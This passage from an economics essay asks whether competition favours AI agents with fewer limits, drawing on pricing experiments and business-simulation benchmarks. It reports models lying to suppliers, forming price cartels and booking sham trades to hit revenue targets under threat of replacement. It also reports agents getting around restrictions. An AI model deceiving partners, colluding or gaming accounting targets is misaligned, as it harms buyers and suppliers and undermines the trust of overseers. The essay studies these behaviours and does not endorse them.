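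Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) analysed it with human managers in mind. The advantage disappears if both owners try it. In this market, each would choose a bonus of 2.4 per unit, and each firm would make 4.8 units and earn only 11.52. Hadfield and Koh warn of a similar race to the bottom among AI agents that bargain with each other, because owners can choose an AI agent's goals more freely than a human employee's.

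### Which bounds could work as commitments

A bound makes an agent do less, so committing to one is more likely to raise a firm's profit when the firm gains by making its rival less aggressive. Suppose Alder and Birch sell slightly different cabinets and choose prices instead of outputs. Each firm sells 12 units minus 3 times its own price plus 2 times its rival's price, and production again costs nothing. If both maximize profit, each charges 3 and earns 27.

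Now Alder gives its agent a price floor of 3.60 and makes sure that Birch knows about it. Birch no longer has to fear being undercut, so its most profitable price rises to 3.20. Alder earns 27.36, slightly more than before, but it grows more slowly than Birch, which earns 30.72. The floor makes Alder safer by Alchian's test of positive profit but hurts it if survival depends on the growth gap.

A bound can work this way only if other firms know about it, believe it will last and change their behaviour because of it. The limit of ten drafts does not work this way, because Birch has no reason to bid differently when Alder's agent stops early. A spending cap in a prompt is a weak commitment, because Alder can delete it. A price floor in a long-term contract with dealers is more believable, as is a cap that only the agent's vendor can lift.

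Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find. A supplier could then check that a cap exists, but not that it will remain, because whoever chooses an agent's goals can abandon a commitment as easily as make one.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that some AI agents keep prices high without an explicit price floor. In their main experiments, two firms sold identical goods that cost 0.10 to make, and buyers were willing to pay up to 0.36. The cheaper firm got all the customers, and firms with equal prices shared them. Under these rules, competitive prices lie between 0.10 and about 0.13.

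The results depended on how the researchers set up the agents, even when the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Some agents chose a new price every period after reading the full record of past prices, including their rival's. When two of these competed, prices stayed so high that buyers got only 15 percent of the gains from trade. Buyers got 95 percent when both competing agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 periods.

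In a second market, where the goods were not identical, the researchers changed one feature of the full-record agents at a time. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary each cut the excess over the competitive price by about half. Asking the agents for a range of prices with probabilities, instead of a single price, made no difference. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

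Agents that keep prices high can prevent the fall in price that Enke's argument requires. If they hold the price of a cabinet at $230, Alder can't go bankrupt because of its 40-cent purchasing limit.

But high prices don't stop one firm from earning more than the other. In one run, an agent with the full record charged the maximum price of 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. Its rival, which chose its prices from a summary, matched that price two thirds of the time and slightly undercut it the rest of the time. The rival took 66 percent of the profit, but the first agent still earned about 87 per period, compared with at most 13 if both firms had charged competitive prices.

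A rival can also end the high prices. The researchers matched a full-record agent against a conventional learning algorithm that used its rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced just below the agent and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the agent stopped charging its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

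Copying could have the same effect. The agents that revised their plans every 25 periods took 71 to 72 percent of the profit against four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. If firms copied these agents because of their high profits, the agents would increasingly compete with each other, and prices would fall close to cost. High prices would then no longer protect limited agents.

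It is unclear how often firms would copy the agents that undercut, because the winner changed with the details. Each setup that mixed differently designed language-model agents was run only once. In two runs with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a full-record agent competed with an agent that saw only a summary. They shared the profit equally when the model's reasoning was off, but the full-record agent took 96 percent when it was on. Adding firms didn't reliably lower prices. Four full-record agents settled at the maximum price, while markets that mixed three agents of different designs ended near the competitive price.

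High prices also attract new firms. *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) analyses a monopolist that invests poorly because it misjudges future demand or costs. Its mistakes reduce its profit, but unless they are extreme it remains profitable forever. If even one firm with accurate forecasts enters the market, the monopolist must become accurate too, or its profit almost certainly falls to zero. Entry is worthwhile in the model whenever it costs less than the monopolist's total profit over time, so competitors can afford to spend more to enter a sheltered market when it is more profitable.

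## What a bound costs a firm, and who covers the loss

New competitors threaten a limited agent only if its limit makes the firm using it grow more slowly than they do. The limit costs the firm the gains it gives up, minus the losses the limit prevents, minus any premium that buyers pay for a more reliable seller.

Suppose Alder's approved supplier list causes it to miss $20,000 a year in savings on hinges but prevents $8,000 a year in losses from bad batches. The list then costs Alder a net $12,000 a year. If builders will pay 30 cents more for a cabinet whose hinges they can trust, Alder gets another $15,000 a year on its 50,000 cabinets, and the list leaves it $3,000 a year ahead. Competition would then make such lists more common.

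Annual averages work well enough for small, frequent losses but are misleading for rare, large ones, because a firm that loses most of its capital has little left to grow from.

### When one disaster cancels years of gains

Suppose a firm with a bounded agent increases its capital by 5 percent every month without fail. A rival with an unbounded agent gains 6 percent in a normal month, but each month it has a 1 percent chance of losing 80 percent of its capital instead, perhaps because the agent signs a ruinous contract. The rival has the higher expected return:

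0.99 × 6% − 0.01 × 80% = 5.14%.

But it has the lower long-run growth. As with the Kelly rule, what counts is the average logarithm of growth, which for the rival is

0.99 × ln 1.06 + 0.01 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.042,

compared with ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049 for the bounded firm. One disaster cancels the rival's advantage from about 176 good months, and disasters come every 100 months on average. The limit is worth keeping unless the monthly chance of disaster is below 0.57 percent. Few owners could tell a risk of 1 percent from one of half a percent after a few years in business.

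The gains from dropping this limit come before the losses, as with the rule that protected Alder from rare frauds. The rival has a 70 percent chance of avoiding a disaster for three years and a 30 percent chance of avoiding one for ten.

So far the rival has borne the whole loss from the disaster. Often someone else bears part of it, such as a lender, an unpaid supplier or a stranger whom the agent has harmed. The next table shows the rival's long-run growth, in logarithms, as outsiders bear more of the loss.

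| Share of the loss that outsiders bear | Rival's own loss in a disaster | Rival's long-run growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 4.16% |
| A quarter | 60% | 4.85% |
| Half | 40% | 5.26% |
| All | 0% | 5.77% |

The bounded firm's growth on this measure is 4.88 percent. The ranking therefore reverses once outsiders bear just over a quarter of the loss, even though the agent is as dangerous as before.

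The outsiders may also cover the loss willingly. If an insurer covered many unbounded firms at a fair price, each would grow by a steady 5.14 percent a month, faster than the bounded firm. If the insurer added more than about 16 percent to that price to cover its own costs, the bounded firm would stay ahead. Even without insurance, a large group of unbounded firms can grow its combined capital faster than a group of bounded ones if disasters strike different firms at different times, although the typical unbounded firm falls behind. Neither insurance nor a large number of firms helps much if all the agents run on one model and fail in the same month.

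An owner who takes such a risk seriously can attach a penalty to the dangerous action or forbid it. Suppose Birch tells its agent to treat an unapproved contract as if it cost $50,000. The agent will sign one whenever it expects to gain more than that. More generally, Brennan and colleagues note that any fixed penalty deters less as the value of finishing the task rises. They find that an absolute prohibition works better where one violation can end a deployment, but a mistaken prohibition can be costly too, since experience can't correct it.

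### Do agents with fewer scruples earn more?

The gains a firm gives up because of a limit are the hardest cost to measure. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a test described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs, which created the test, also runs a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena.

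In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but the testers found none of the lying and power-seeking they had seen in several earlier Claude models. It also earned much less than its predecessors. This doesn't prove that good behaviour reduces profit, because most of the model's failures had nothing to do with scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless membership scheme. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped.

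Honesty might partly explain why Opus 4.8 failed. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those negotiated by Opus 4.7, which was willing to deceive suppliers. But Opus 4.8 did much better when the testers lowered its reasoning effort, which suggests that much of the problem was memory. With more reasoning, it filled its memory faster and had to summarize its history more often.

Less scrupulous models didn't reliably win either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that lied to a supplier about having a competing quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In other simulations by the company, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Yet over five runs of the Arena, Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude.

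Refunds give a rough idea of what one scruple costs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, or roughly 1 percent of Opus 5's reported average final balance of $11,182. A model that runs its business slightly better can easily cover that cost. But if two firms used the same model, that 1 percent might be the only difference between them.

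These comparisons also leave out most of what buyers might pay for reliability. Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest product, so an honest seller has little chance to charge more.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated trade between firms instead. Six AI agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. Eight models took turns running one roaster, while a fixed model ran the other five firms. Over three runs each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of about $15,900, GPT-6 Astra $14,400 and the next best model $5,600.

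Nobody committed fraud in those runs, so the ranking shows how much a firm can gain by bargaining hard within the rules, not how much honesty costs it. On average, Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers 15 percent less than they asked, while the other models offered 2 to 9 percent less. It paid about $4 a kilogram for beans that cost other models $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues note that most of this advantage came out of the farms' income. A limit on how hard an agent may bargain would therefore have cost the roaster money and helped its suppliers.

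*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reached the more encouraging conclusion that ethical agents earn more. Its agents chose internet memes to post and earned points when people liked them. Some memes contained slurs, false claims or calls for violence. When the researchers told agents they had to hit a financial target to stay in the game, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. In a tournament among the ten, the three agents that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last.

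But the game's designers had moderators remove 30 percent of harmful posts and gave harmful memes a lower expected payoff than harmless ones in every round. The evidence from agents playing alone is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a correlation of 0.37 between ethical choices and returns across 20 combinations of model and condition, but the returns it lists for them give a correlation of only about 0.05. Gemma3-12B, which chose harmful memes 90 percent of the time under pressure, had the third-highest return of the 20.

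When firms combine agents, the agents' limits may also weaken. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with organizations of several agents on business problems such as hospital costs and painkiller sales. The organizations were more willing to pursue the business goal at the expense of ethics. The researchers scored the agents' solutions, not actual profits, so the study gives little evidence of which kind of agent would grow faster.

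Real deployments are better evidence about wide autonomy, but there are few of them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Anthropic thought the model came close to success but failed in curious ways. Futurism described a similar experiment in a newspaper's offices, where an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. A second agent was acting as chief executive at the time. A rule limiting purchases to snacks and drinks would have cost the business almost nothing and might have saved it.

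Such a rule is worth less as agents get better at running a shop, because it prevents fewer losses but still blocks the same gains. So a firm might sensibly remove a limit that was profitable a year earlier. But newer models aren't always better at avoiding these losses. A ban on paying unknown wholesalers would have saved far more money with Opus 4.8 than with the older Opus 4.7.

### Developers that held back in 2026

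Some AI developers restrained themselves in public, which gave the selection argument something like a real test in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it replaced that policy with one under which, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the selection argument, we should expect this kind of change, since a pause hurts a company most when its rivals keep going. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

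In September, by contrast, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after incidents in which its agents got around their restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Yet Axios reported on September 29 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reports in mid-August had put its revenue at just over $40 billion a year.

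Neither company's figure comes from audited accounts. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two OpenAI figures imply a rise of about 70 percent in less than two months, which is so large that they may measure different things. Annualized revenue scales a short period up to a full year, so one unusually good month can distort it. We also can't tell from these figures how many customers left, stayed or postponed a purchase because of a pause.

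Even audited figures could not isolate the effect of the pause. Demand for AI was growing quickly for both companies, and the September revenue figure appeared only days after OpenAI paused. If the pause drove customers away, most of them would leave later, when a rival released a model that OpenAI couldn't match. OpenAI also paused because of incidents, so any loss of business might come from those instead. A fair test would need two similar developers, only one of which paused, and at least a year of accounts from each.

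A developer restraining itself is also different from an agent being bounded. A pause in training limits the developer, but its customers can keep using the models they already have. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, put no new limit on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Conversely, a developer could train new models as fast as it can and sell each one with a strict spending cap.

### How outside money suspends selection

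An expensive mistake would soon hurt Alder, but it may not soon hurt a company with generous investors. In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI expected very large losses until 2030, and Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, OpenAI could cover $30 billion of losses by selling about 2 percent of the company, compared with about 21 percent at a tenth of the valuation.

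Suppose two developers each have $10 billion of capital. The cautious one loses $2 billion a year and its rival loses $1 billion. If investors put $5 billion into the cautious developer and $4 billion into its rival, both grow by $3 billion, so they stay equal in size despite the extra billion that caution costs. If investors put $5 billion into each, the cautious developer grows by 30 percent and its rival by 40 percent.

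Selection then depends on what investors want and believe. They might fund caution because they expect laws or customers to reward it later, or they might insist that the company drop its limits to grow faster. They may also be wrong, and mistaken investors can keep their wealth for a long time if their errors offset one another. Losses at a developer are therefore poor evidence that competition will soon remove it or its policies. Funding protects the company only until the money runs out, and a company that needs a new round every year has to persuade investors each time.

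### How law and audits change what pays

A fine or a lawsuit can move a loss from outsiders back to the firm that caused it, even if the law behind it doesn't mention AI. In the example of the monthly disasters, the bounded firm wins if the rival has to cover damage worth more than 59 percent of its capital.

One such law is the Sherman Act, the American statute that makes price-fixing a crime. Buyers can also sue for three times what a price-fixing agreement cost them. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents agree to add $2 to the price of a cabinet, and Birch makes an extra $100,000. As with the fine for untested hinges, whether the agreement is profitable depends on the chance that buyers find out, sue and win. Leaving criminal penalties aside, an agent that refuses to collude earns its owner more if that chance exceeds one in three.

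The calculation shows why detection matters as much as punishment, and some agents' behaviour is consistent with it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act but later moved towards similar coordination. Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that Fable 5's refusal depended on how easily each offence could be detected, not on how much harm it did.

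Accounting rules can have the same effect as a law. In a separate 30-day experiment, Sugiura and colleagues told the models running both coffee roasters that they would lose their jobs if they missed a revenue target of $20,000, which was more than any model had reached without a target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that both could book $30,000 of revenue. Copies of Astra ran both roasters and made such trades in all three runs, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in two of three. Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, refused every time.

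The researchers then set a target for net income instead. When the roasters could keep the overpriced goods on their books at the price they had paid, 6 of 12 runs contained a sham trade. This fell to 1 of 12 when the researchers wrote unsold goods down to their market value at the end. The two copies of Astra tried to get around the new rule by trading specialty coffee at the highest price it would accept. In a further test, adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the trades at inflated prices. The roasters then pursued the target lawfully, for example by selling below cost.

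While sham trades counted as revenue in that market, an honest agent that refused to make them risked being replaced by one that did. Once the rule excluded those trades, refusing put the agent at little disadvantage. The experiment had only three runs for each pair of models, and a real auditor would have to find the sham trades before excluding them.

A penalty can also select against agents without deterring them. In the meme game, agents chose harmful memes in 63 percent of rounds that followed a removal and in 35 percent of those that followed a clean round. The agents that posted the most harmful memes were also the most likely to have a post removed, so the difference doesn't prove that punishment made any agent worse. But there is no sign that they learned from the removals. They went on losing points, and in a market where points were capital, they would have shrunk without changing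 their behaviour.

Liability works less well when nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control, and that the law of agency usually limits an employer's liability to what its agent had real or apparent authority to do. If courts applied those rules to AI unchanged, a firm that told its agent only to "make money" might avoid paying for some losses that a firm with precise instructions would have to cover, so the law would favour loose instructions. One alternative is to register each AI agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. Another is to let people sue the agent itself, which would help victims only if the agent owned enough assets to pay them.

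Registration could also increase what buyers pay for a limit, since buyers can reward reliability only if they can see it. A shared record of broken contracts would let builders avoid firms whose agents had cheated before. But Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their records, and that when buyers remember past conduct for a long time, they can end up concentrating on a few agents with good histories.

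A law can also directly require every firm in a market to keep the limit. Then no firm can grow faster by dropping it, except by breaking the law or moving abroad. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. But as *The National Law Review* reported, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, a firm that pays people to check its hiring agent's decisions may have to compete with firms that don't.
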